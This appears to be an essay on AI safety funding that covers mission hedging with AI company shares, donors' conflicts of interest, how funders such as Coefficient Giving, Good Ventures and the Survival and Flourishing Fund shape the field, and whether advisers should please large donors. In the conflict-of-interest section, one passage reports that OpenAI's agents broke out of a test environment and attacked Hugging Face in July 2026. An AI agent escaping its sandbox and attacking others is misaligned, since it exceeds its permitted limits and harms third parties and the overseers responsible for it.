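People who worry about AI can have a charitable reason to own AI shares. Mission hedging means holding investments that gain value when the problem a donor wants to solve gets worse, so that the donor has the most to give when money is most needed.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to invest for five years and thinks fast and slow AI progress equally likely. A broad investment fund would grow to $150 million in either case. AI shares would grow to $240 million if progress is fast but shrink to $60 million if it is slow. Both investments would be worth $150 million on average, so the donor can't expect to make more money from AI shares than from the fund.

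The donor also thinks that a dollar of safety spending does three times as much good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater. Let $1 million do one unit of good in the slow case and three in the fast case:

| Investment | Good done if AI is fast | Good done if AI is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fund | 150 × 3 = 450 | 150 × 1 = 150 | 300 |
| AI shares | 240 × 3 = 720 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 390 |

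Although the expected amount of money is the same, the AI shares do 30% more good on average because more of the money arrives when each dollar matters most.

The result depends on how much good a dollar is assumed to do in each case. Safety spending might be more useful if AI progress is slow, because fast progress could leave too little time for research to help. If a dollar did three times as much good in the slow case as in the fast case, the AI shares would do 210 units of good on average, 30% less than the broad fund.

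A new donor's best investment also depends on what other donors own. For example, existing donors might own so many AI shares that the field would spend $4 billion a year if progress is fast and $1 billion if it is slow. The problem is three times as important in the fast case, but four times as much money is available. If returns to spending are logarithmic, the next dollar does more good in the slow case, so a new donor should avoid AI shares.

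AI safety may come to rely on wealth from AI companies. Transformer valued the Anthropic founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, using the company's valuation in February 2026. By November, the pledge was worth $112 billion. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the field will have a very large hedge, even if nobody planned one, and donors with other kinds of wealth would be more useful if they didn't invest it in AI.

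AI shares also work as a hedge only if their price rises with the danger, but the price depends on expected profits, which can move for other reasons. Fierce competition could make AI more capable but less profitable, leaving safety donors poorer as the risk rose. A serious accident could do the same. Donors also have to sell their shares and spend the money before a catastrophe, so a donor who waits for the highest price may wait too long. Anthropic's founders can't yet sell most of their shares. That restriction will end by late 2027, but it would be a serious problem if the greatest danger came first.

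Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund contains a strong hedge of this kind. The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the $83 share price. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the shares, the fund would own about 7% of Anthropic, and its value would more than double to roughly $148 billion. The hedge suits job losses better than extinction, because AI companies will probably earn most when their products replace the most labour.

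### What does it cost a safety donor to own AI shares?

Buying AI shares can help finance the development that the donor fears if the company receives the purchase price, as it does in a funding round. Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments in 2021 therefore paid directly for Anthropic's work. A $10 million contribution to that round would have been 8% of the total. In the 2026 share sale, $100 million would have been about 0.1% of the total, and another buyer would almost certainly have taken the shares.

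Someone who now buys Anthropic shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not Anthropic. Large purchases can support the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but the effect is very small for most donors. The objection is therefore strongest against early investors, but they can't undo their contribution by selling, because the company has already spent the money.

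Donors can also make a company look safer than it is. When people known for worrying about extinction invest in an AI company, others may conclude that its plans are careful enough. Researchers may feel more comfortable working there, and politicians may see less need for rules. An early investor could reply that having a safety-minded developer at the frontier is better than leaving the field to less careful rivals. The company's share price doesn't show whether that benefit outweighed the harm of making the company look safer than it was.

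Gene Sperling, an economist who oversaw pandemic relief under President Biden, warned in La Nación that mass gifts of shares could win a company public support and weaken reasonable attempts to regulate it. He was discussing Elon Musk's proposal to give every American child a share in SpaceX, but a charity that expects large gifts of Anthropic shares would also have a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

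A fall in AI share prices could also cut safety budgets. Suppose donors with AI fortunes supply half of a field's $3 billion annual budget by giving away a fixed percentage of their holdings each year. If AI shares fell by half, the field would lose $750 million a year, a quarter of its budget. The collapse of FTX showed how badly a sudden loss of funding can hurt organisations that have already hired staff.

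TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when they needed more checking. This is true if the fall follows an accident, or if companies respond to lower profits by taking less care. It is less convincing if prices fall because AI progress has stalled, since the field would then have more time and could manage with less money each year. Higher interest rates could also lower share prices without changing the danger.

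Philanthropic safety budgets don't yet depend mainly on the value of AI laboratories. Coefficient's money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, and much of that is already in a foundation. The dependence will grow if Anthropic's staff and founders become major donors. These donors could limit it by selling shares steadily once the rules allow and keeping enough money in safer investments to cover several years of promised grants. They would give up part of the hedge, but their grantees could hire without worrying about the stock market.

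### Why critics see a conflict of interest

A donor who owns part of an AI company may gain or lose money from their own grants. A campaign for slower AI development could lower the value of their shares. Research that makes AI systems more reliable could raise it, as could rules that burden a competitor more than the donor's company. The donor might favour the profitable kinds of work without noticing, and outsiders can't easily tell this bias from an honest judgement.

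The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how donors' investments can raise suspicion about even careful work. In July 2026 the agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, and Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A critic could claim that findings against OpenAI would help Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the investment influenced the work, and OpenAI chose Redwood. But the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the donors had never owned shares in Anthropic.

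Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". There are close personal ties, however. Transformer notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. (Transformer discloses a tie of its own, since Coefficient is its main funder.)

The conflict is greater when a foundation's wealth consists mostly of shares in the company it might criticise. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for research that exposed a serious flaw and lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.8 billion. That is nearly 14 times the $130 million of AI resilience grants it was finalising in June. But unlike other funders, the foundation has a board that controls the company and could order changes directly. Whether the board uses that power may matter much more for safety than the grants do.

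### Moving the Anthropic stake to a nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic's total value has at least roughly quadrupled since then. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, they could now be worth up to about $2 billion, allowing for some dilution by new shares.

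After the move, the couple could no longer profit personally from the stake, but they still had a charitable interest in Anthropic's success, because a higher share price means more money for causes they support. That interest is probably weak, since in November 2025 the stake was worth only about 2% of the roughly $21 billion held by Moskovitz and the couple's foundation. Even at $2 billion, the stake would be a modest part of what they can give.

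WFTV reports that the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders can't check who decides when to sell or where the proceeds will go. A published schedule for selling the shares would help, because nobody could then time a sale to suit a grant or a policy campaign. The transfer also doesn't cover other investments, and any shares Moskovitz still owns in Meta, Facebook's parent company, could create a similar conflict.

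### Giving new shares to the Against Malaria Foundation

Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for its own investments in October 2026. It sometimes invests in companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work, and expects to make several more such investments over the coming years. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will normally donate the resulting shares at once to the foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in those companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, though their eventual value is uncertain.

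This solves a problem that remains with the nonprofit vehicle. If one of the companies succeeds, the profit pays for mosquito nets, and Coefficient gets no extra money for AI policy grants. The Against Malaria Foundation doesn't work on AI policy, so its financial stake in the companies is unlikely to influence the rules for AI.

Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. Suppose the malaria charity sells some of the shares for $300 million. Coefficient, which has promised $2 billion for malaria work in 2027 and 2028, could later give $300 million less to malaria and spend the savings on AI policy. It would then be as well off as if it had kept the shares. Coefficient may have no such intention, and the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, so the extra money needn't replace anyone's grants. Coefficient could rule this out by promising to leave its other malaria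 funding unchanged, but it would find it hard to prove what it would otherwise have given.

The policy also covers only future investments, so it doesn't apply to the old Anthropic stake, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. It gives up mission hedging too, because if an AI company succeeded, the returns would fund malaria nets when AI safety might need the money most. Coefficient evidently thinks a reputation for independence matters more. That seems reasonable for an organisation that funds policy work, since lawmakers can ignore advice from anyone they suspect of having a financial motive.

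Giving away shares can't remove personal connections. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It says these ties can provide useful knowledge as well as create conflicts, and that the organisation aims to deal with them openly and fairly. A grantmaker whose friends work at Anthropic may understand the company better but find it harder to fund its critics.

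### Refusing the money altogether

The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding.

This removes the most direct form of dependence. AI companies can't pressure Astralis by threatening to withdraw gifts, and Astralis has no reason to please their employees as potential donors. This independence is particularly useful now that Astralis is considering work on the oversight of AI companies.

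Astralis's ban on donations, as Manifund describes it, mentions AI companies and their employees but not investors. Someone who owned $1 billion of Anthropic shares but had never worked there could apparently still give, and former employees might be able to as well. Even a donor with no other connection to the industry may own AI shares through a pension or index fund. Astralis could extend the ban to large shareholders, but it would have to set a threshold and ask donors about their investments. It also can't prevent its grantees from accepting AI money elsewhere.

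The main drawback of refusing such gifts is the lost funding. If every safety organisation refused them, the field would lose access to Anthropic employees, who may be the most sympathetic group of new donors it has ever had. Some of them understand the technology well and want to fund scrutiny of their own employer. A technical research group can accept their gifts with fairly little harm, because other scientists can test its results. Organisations that audit AI companies or campaign for laws to restrain them have more to lose, because their influence depends on people trusting their judgement. These organisations have the strongest reason to refuse, but they can afford to do so only if other donors fund their work.

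## How do large donors affect which risks and remedies get funded?

Donors influence a field in three ways. They choose among the proposals they receive (selection), applicants adjust their plans to please donors (tailoring), and people whose views don't fit the donors' leave the field or never enter it (exit). Any of these could produce the same list of grants, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

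| Route | What would show it | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Donors treat equally good proposals differently depending on the subject or the applicant | Refusing weak proposals |
| Tailoring | A group changes its plans after a donor's priorities change, or describes the same work differently to different donors | A sincere change of mind |
| Exit | People explain why they left or didn't apply, and their accounts match what donors refused | Leaving for better pay or other interests |

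Grant lists normally include only funded projects, but a few funders publish more. According to Manifund, its programme grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in a round that closed in July 2026. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and a refusal in that round was weak evidence of poor quality. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond those Jaan Tallinn funded that year, though neither source can include projects that nobody proposed.

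Some donors openly encourage founders to tailor projects to the donor's priorities. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new AI safety organisations and publishes a list of the initiatives it wants. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Founders may fully believe in the ideas they pick from the list, and a donor can often fill a gap faster by asking for what it wants. But as more founders work from the list, Coefficient's staff gain more control over what the field tries next.

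### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) announced on 14 June that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would stop funding some kinds of work through Open Philanthropy. The foundation said the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default.

The announcements didn't list the areas, and Berger named only one, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, a participant added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and, less certainly, gene editing. Another said some of the cuts were in AI. Oliver Habryka said his nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, could apparently no longer receive Open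 Philanthropy grants even though it works on AI safety.

Good Ventures attributed the decision to rapid growth, which it said had stretched its leaders too thin. They wanted to focus on fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on and had time to engage with. The foundation also said the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was worried about public relations, but he said in the discussion that this description was too narrow. He listed other limits, "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". He took back an early remark about digital minds because readers had misunderstood it, and later explained that he wanted another donor to fund the subject.

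Moskovitz also explained why he couldn't leave such decisions to others. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but he became known locally as a supporter, and a public clarification helped only a little. When he once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker to fund unusual work, his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible.

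Good Ventures has provided unusually good evidence that a donor's preferences affect which work gets funded. A refusal may normally mean that the project was weak, but Good Ventures said it was very likely passing up "significant opportunities for impact". Its decision depended on how strongly it believed in the work and whether it was willing to answer for it.

Habryka objected that the policy was closer to a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions" than to a shorter list of priorities. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". A group can propose a different project if a donor funds fewer topics, but that won't help if the donor objects to the group's community.

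The policy was also hard to follow because Moskovitz chose not to explain specific decisions, saying that critics used each extra detail to attack him. Cautious applicants therefore had to guess what it ruled out, and some might have avoided more than he intended.

Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said he hadn't intended one. An admission by the donor is more credible than a complaint from a rejected applicant, but Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's impression of how people in the field felt. Nobody counted the projects that people dropped, so the size of the effect is unknown.

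### What grantees did next

Even a cut of less than 5% in a large donor's giving can be a very large loss for the recipients. If a hypothetical foundation gave $600 million a year, a 5% cut would be $30 million, close to the total grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on this money for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reports that the Navigation Fund agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but that its other work in these areas had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also seems to have lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. It raised some replacement funds but had no long-term commitments. Other donors stepped in, as Good Ventures had hoped, but only for part of the work.

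Habryka's case is the clearest documented example of a grantee changing its plans because of a funder. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from building systems to help other donors give money away. When Lightcone applied for a renewal in about 2023, the staff declined to fund anything except LessWrong, its discussion site. He said this was a substantial reason he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to attract new funders.

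Another participant offered an innocent explanation, that Tallinn naturally paid for these systems because he already wanted to use them. Habryka agreed that refusing to pay wasn't crazy, but thought the discouragement had done more harm. Moskovitz said he was sorry if any discouragement had happened and that he, too, wanted more funders. By 2026 Moskovitz was offering money to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new system for many donors, so the disagreement didn't permanently exclude Habryka from his funding.

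Good Ventures partly reversed its policy in October 2025. Berger wrote that it would again consider work on digital minds, as well as a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future. He didn't think the change was very large, because Open Philanthropy could by then send more proposals to other donors.

The reversal suggests that the restrictions had also affected which political approaches to AI could get money. It came almost 16 months after the withdrawal. By then, a researcher on a one-year grant could have found other work, and rebuilding a team takes longer than announcing that a subject is open for funding again.

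### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves evaluation to outside recommenders, which might limit a donor's influence. The results of its 2026 main round, which Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding, differed greatly from the estimates in *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The recommended amounts are as of 15 October, after the fund had lowered its total from $64.58 million.

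| Who recommended the money | Estimate | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six recommenders | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track, three recommenders | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track, three recommenders | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $10.40 million |
| **Total** | **$14–28 million** | **$63.13 million** |

It is normal for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to distribute more than it estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024, none of which fell below its estimate. One round in 2023 was forecast to distribute $10 million and distributed $21 million. But in 2026 the Freedom Track's total was about 8 to 16 times its estimate, while the Main Track's stayed within its estimated range.

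Recommenders in every track evaluated the same eligible applications, so each track's total is the amount directed by its recommenders. The Freedom Track's $31.22 million therefore isn't a budget for projects about freedom. Each Freedom Track recommender directed $10.4 million on average, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track recommender.

Part of the difference may come from the recommenders. Under the S-process, a recommender who sees no value in giving any applicant more than a certain sum will direct less money than one who favours very large grants. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 recommenders, gives the example of a colleague who at first assigned no value to grant money beyond $1.7 million per applicant. But Tallinn and Moskovitz also set each recommender's weight, so they could change the outcome by favouring some recommenders over others, without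 rejecting any application.

### The advisory panel and the grants that didn't go ahead

In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, added another check by asking outside organisations to review 30–35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. Nine took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

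Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) states that the panel's opinions are not binding and that the panel has no formal role in the S-process. This corrects early messages to the fund's evaluators, which said the panel voted on grants and could veto them. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the mistake, which came from confusion inside the company about the panel's purpose.

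With the correction, the veto belongs to SFC itself, which can decline to facilitate a grant when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. SFC used the panel's opinions to help decide. Ashkie acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said that SFC had not facilitated some grants that evaluators had recommended.

SFC had invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, so panel members might have been judging their competitors, though they probably also knew the work better than most outsiders. SFC shares a member's individual answers only with its own staff and the funders. That lets members speak freely about other groups, but an organisation hoping for a grant from Tallinn or Moskovitz might hesitate to criticise a project it thought that funder liked.

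The application process in this round might also have discouraged some people from applying. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls the application exceptionally long and says it deters promising projects. Applicants waited five months for a decision. SFC replied that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, and that it had approved over $8 million in quicker speculation grants in April and May. A scientist used to American health research grants, whose applications can exceed 100 pages, found the fund's form much easier. Applications rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026, so whatever attracted applicants outweighed any deterrent effect.

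A donor can also withdraw support for reasons unrelated to the project. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth. It said he had made public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant. Funders are entitled to choose whom they support, but other grantees now know that they can lose money over their public statements even after an award has been announced. Some may avoid legitimate controversy as well as abusive remarks.

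### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds for effective altruists, closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund reports that the outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies and grants for work close to policy.

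Their account fits exit better than selection, since the managers wanted to make grants that were difficult for their institution. It doesn't show that a large donor objected. Such grants may be hard for a charity for legal and administrative reasons, because it has to check that an individual or a company uses the money for a charitable purpose. After leaving the institution, several of the managers planned to continue in the field part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot of the old fund.

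The fund had been shrinking before it closed. It made 100–200 grants worth about $5–6 million each year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, worth $1.2 million. The database may still be incomplete, because staff recently added seven back-dated grants for early 2026. When the fund closed, it had about $3.7 million left. About $2.8 million was for existing applicants and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million was to start the new fund.

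Small grants affect which organisations larger donors can fund later. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large grants to established organisations depend on the small grants that got those organisations started. If no one pays for a newcomer's first six months of work on an unusual idea, no organisation will exist for a large donor to consider five years later.

BlueDot Impact now makes far more small grants than the Long-Term Future Fund ever did, so newcomers have not lost their main source of money. But BlueDot received $25.6 million in 2025 from Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the Long-Term Future Fund, so neither was fully independent of the field's largest funder. The new fund says it will support individuals and work on AI governance, two areas close to those that caused friction before. It had published no grants by 1 November,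 so it is too early to tell whether the friction has gone.

### Do donors prefer technical research to slowing AI?

Technical researchers try to make AI systems safer, while campaigners for restrictions want laws or agreements that limit what companies build or how fast they build it. The purposes that funders list in Manifund's bulletin differ noticeably by type of donor:

| Donor | Money | Work it names |
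|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Computing valued at $250 million over five years, pledged in October 2026 | Safety and security of AI agents |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million expected in 2026 (estimate) | Trustworthy AI, interpretability, safety of interacting AI systems |
| Mercor | $5 million pledged in September 2026 | Misalignment, interpretability, control and similar research |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million pledged over three to seven years | Several risks, including work on international agreements and their verification |
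| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.10 million recommended in 2026 | Restrictions on AI, as well as constructive uses and technical safeguards |

NVIDIA sells chips to AI developers, and Mercor sells them the work of human experts. Both companies could lose a lot of business if AI development were limited, so unsurprisingly neither offers money to campaign for a limit. The two companies may also be funding the work they know best. Schmidt Sciences has a more ordinary reason to favour technical projects, because it supports academic research in many fields.

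At least one major donor, Tallinn, openly supports restrictions on AI. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres, committees that can veto AI projects, and off-switches. He invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of these measures could reduce the value of companies he has backed. Applicants can read his priorities in advance, which may encourage proposals that other donors would discourage.

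Tallinn's listed priorities don't show how much of his $34.10 million supports restrictions. Finding that out would require sorting the round's 115 grants by purpose. The organisers' rules may also have worked against his priorities. *SFF is very suboptimal* says that the fund tried eligibility policies meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects, and that these policies wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain. SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

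Few people would object to the rule about violence. The rule about debate is much broader, because a campaign to stop companies from building a product will usually anger someone. Depending on how SFC applies it, the rule could exclude a few reckless projects or a large part of the movement to slow AI. Another 2026 recommender endorsed the critique but wrote that the fund had suggested waiting to discuss their main concern until it had a final policy in September.

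The Future of Life Institute also supports public campaigning. Its online media programme favours content about the industry's "race-to-replace" and the risk of losing control of AI. Coefficient funds AI policy as well as technical work, but its published totals don't show how much goes to people who want AI development to slow down.

Dollar totals would overstate donors' preference for technical work, because that work can require expensive computing. Suppose a donor values a technical laboratory and a campaign group equally and fully funds both. Each has ten staff who cost $300,000 apiece, but the laboratory also needs $7 million of computing. The laboratory gets $10 million and the campaign group gets $3 million, so 77% of the money goes to technical research. Grant lists may also omit money spent on elections and lobbying, which would hide more of the political work.

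Some technical projects are also meant to make restrictions possible, so labeling them only "technical" or only "restrictive" would be misleading. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce agreed limits on their use. In 2026 it announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another for security problems before a model's release. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders put in twice as much.

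A fairer test would be to compare technical and restrictive proposals that the same recommenders rated equally and see which received money. SFC could already run much of this test, because it has the recommenders' evaluations from 2026 and knows which recommended grants it declined to facilitate.

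## Should cause prioritisation avoid alienating large donors?

Changing a ranking of the world's problems to keep a large donor would usually do more harm than good, because other people rely on it too. But an organisation can accommodate donors without changing its conclusions, and refusing all accommodation could cost a field a lot of money for little benefit. The temptation to change a ranking is strong in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is forecast to supply more than half the philanthropic money in 2026. Coefficient has also been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which publishes one of the best-known rankings.

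### Four ways to accommodate a donor

Suppose a research group concludes that the next dollar would do most good if it paid for campaigns to slow AI development, with technical safety research in second place. The group's largest donor owns shares in an AI company and dislikes such campaigns. Advice not to alienate the donor could mean any of these:

| Kind of accommodation | What the group does |
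|---|---|
| Changing the ranking | Puts technical research first |
| Softening the presentation | Keeps campaigns first, but describes them in terms the donor finds less provocative |
| Advising within the donor's values | Keeps the public ranking, and privately tells the donor which technical projects are best |
| Staying silent | Publishes nothing about slowing AI |

Few people, if any, openly defend changing the ranking of causes to avoid alienating large donors. This may be because the practice works only while donors don't know about it. A donor who learned that researchers had changed their conclusions to please him would trust them less and might stop funding the research. The lack of public defenders is therefore weak evidence of how often it happens.

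In *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), Nick Whitaker argues that supporting effective altruist ideas should be "as cheap as possible" for donors, barring obvious ethical breaches, so that more money reaches neglected causes. He was opposing a plan to make donors prove their commitment by handing over much of their wealth, but the same reasoning counts against needlessly provocative language.

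Bostrom openly treated a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, while later definitions refer more vaguely to humanity's "potential". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say they think the vaguer wording can hide the same values, which Bostrom's readers could see and reject. This is a reason to be careful with neutral wording, but softening seems harmless as long as a careful reader can still work out what the researchers concluded and why.

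Advising donors within their own values is normal in philanthropy. A commenter on *Doing prioritization better* says that philanthropists usually treat causes as impossible to compare and look for the best charity in whichever area they feel passionate about. Effective altruists reject that attitude because they want to compare causes too. But a donor who will only fund climate work does more good with an excellent climate charity than with a poor one. An adviser can help with that choice and still mention, at least once, that another cause might do more good.

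*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a forum post written after the FTX collapse, argues that withholding accurate criticism does net harm even after allowing for lost funding. That is plausible for a whole field but less so for the person who has to speak. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of losing a $100,000 grant by criticising a $20 million programme, and the criticism would improve the programme's results by 1%. The field would gain about $200,000, but the researcher would lose $10,000 on average and receive almost none of the gain. This is the same public-good problem that leads countries to spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

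Groups sometimes withhold conclusions for reasons unrelated to donors. Biosecurity researchers, for example, have good reason not to publish a list of the most dangerous ways to alter a virus. But a group that withholds a conclusion for safety reasons should be able to explain why to someone, even if it can't publish the details.

### When could a worse ranking do more good?

The best argument for changing a ranking to suit a large donor is that it may bring in much more money. Suppose an organisation with an independent ranking would raise $4 million and spend it on the best available projects. If it adjusted the ranking to suit the donor, it would raise $10 million, but all the money would go to projects that do half as much good per dollar. That would do as much good as spending $5 million on the best projects, which is more than the organisation would achieve with its independent ranking.

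However, small donors also use the ranking to choose charities, and graduates use it to choose careers. If the adjusted ranking leads them to make worse choices, with a loss of 1.5 units, the accommodating organisation's total falls to 3.5, below the independent one's. Moving $3 million of other people's money from the best projects to projects half as good would lose that much. Moving anything over $2 million would reverse the original result.

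The answer depends on several other assumptions as well. Each row of this table starts from the basic example and changes one thing:

| Assumption | Independent ranking | Accommodating ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4 | 5 |
| The ranking misleads other people, at a cost of 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| The donor's extra $6 million would otherwise go to projects a fifth as good as the best | 5.2 | 5 |
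| There is an even chance that the donor accepts the independent ranking and gives the $6 million anyway | 7 | 5 |
| The organisation keeps its ranking but advises the donor separately, on projects half as good | 7 | 5 |
| The donor is much larger, so accommodation brings in $40 million | 4 | 20 |

Accommodating large donors looks worse once we consider what they would do otherwise. Most would use the money for something else, so the organisation should count only the improvement over that use. An unwelcome conclusion also might not drive the donor away. In the basic example, changing the ranking is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the donor is above five in six.

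Giving separate advice does as well as a 50% chance of persuading the large donor, because the small donors' $4 million still goes to the best projects. This works only if the large donor can tolerate a public ranking he disagrees with. Some donors can, but others may not want to be associated with an organisation that publishes conclusions they find embarrassing, as Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 suggested.

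The last row is the hardest case for defenders of independence. With $40 million at stake, the changed ranking would have to mislead people into moving $32 million of other money before independence was the better choice. The case for pleasing a donor therefore grows stronger as funding becomes more concentrated, because an organisation with ten equal donors can survive annoying one of them, while an organisation that annoys its only large donor may have to close.

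### Whose money is it?

Whitaker starts from the premise that donors may spend their own money as they like. He argues that when Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna took an interest in effective altruism, they did not agree to let its members control their giving. Charities could try to gain that control by jointly refusing Open Philanthropy's money, but tens or perhaps hundreds of people would have to risk their livelihoods. The attempt would probably reduce donations, and new donors would be reluctant to join a community that threatened its supporters.

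Whitaker also thinks that Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff make better funding decisions than almost any other effective altruist would, because they have studied the questions more deeply. He regards conflicts of interest and insularity as small problems by comparison.

A participant in the same discussion, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, disputes the title, arguing that many charity workers have also contributed resources to the movement by giving up a great deal of income. Someone who takes a $100,000 charity job instead of a $300,000 company job gives up $200,000 a year, as much as many wealthy donors give. The participant adds that fortunes come partly from luck, and that a fair division should also take account of people who tried to earn money for the cause and failed.

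This gives workers a reasonable moral claim to be heard, but that claim would be hard to turn into a share of the budget. Nobody knows what each person would have earned elsewhere, and many employees accept lower pay partly because they enjoy the work.

Neither side's argument supports changing a ranking. A donor's right to spend $10 million on a favourite project doesn't include a right to have researchers call it the best project. Whitaker's argument supports a donor's freedom to ignore advice, and donors still have that freedom when the advice is honest.

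Accommodation might still help if an adviser can persuade a donor gradually, since someone the donor trusts may be able to raise an unwelcome subject that an outsider can't. In the basic example, an adviser who kept the donor's goodwill and slowly moved the projects from half as good as the best to nine-tenths as good would raise the total from 5 units to 9. But the adviser has to keep a record of which projects are better. If the organisation has already changed its ranking, the donor will have no reason to think that other projects are better.

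People can also disagree publicly with a donor and still persuade them. Moskovitz wrote under Whitaker's post that Open Philanthropy seemed reasonably responsive to views on the forum. Good Ventures reopened some subjects in 2025, after critics had complained loudly about its withdrawal. Nobody has shown that the complaints caused the change, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

### What donors lose when advisers try to please them

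A ranking is useful to donors only if it could have come out differently. Suppose a donor prefers AI projects to nuclear ones but thinks each is equally likely to be better, and an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. If that adviser recommends AI, the donor can be 80% confident that AI is better.

Now suppose the adviser wants to please the donor, and recommends AI half the time when the evidence favours nuclear work. The adviser will recommend AI in 90% of the cases where AI really is better and in 60% of those where it isn't. A recommendation of AI should then raise the donor's confidence only to

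0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If the adviser always recommends what the donor prefers, the donor's confidence should stay at 50%, and the donor has paid for nothing.

A donor who doesn't know about the adviser's bias is worse off than one who does, because he will be 80% confident when he should be 60% confident. He may give more money as a result. If the bias later becomes known, donors will doubt the adviser's honest recommendations too, including those that happened to match what a donor wanted.

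This argument is weaker for donors who have already chosen a cause and only want help acting on that choice. They can buy advice about which nuclear charity is well run without paying anyone to compare nuclear weapons with AI. The harm comes from selling that advice as an independent comparison of causes.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the dominant approach

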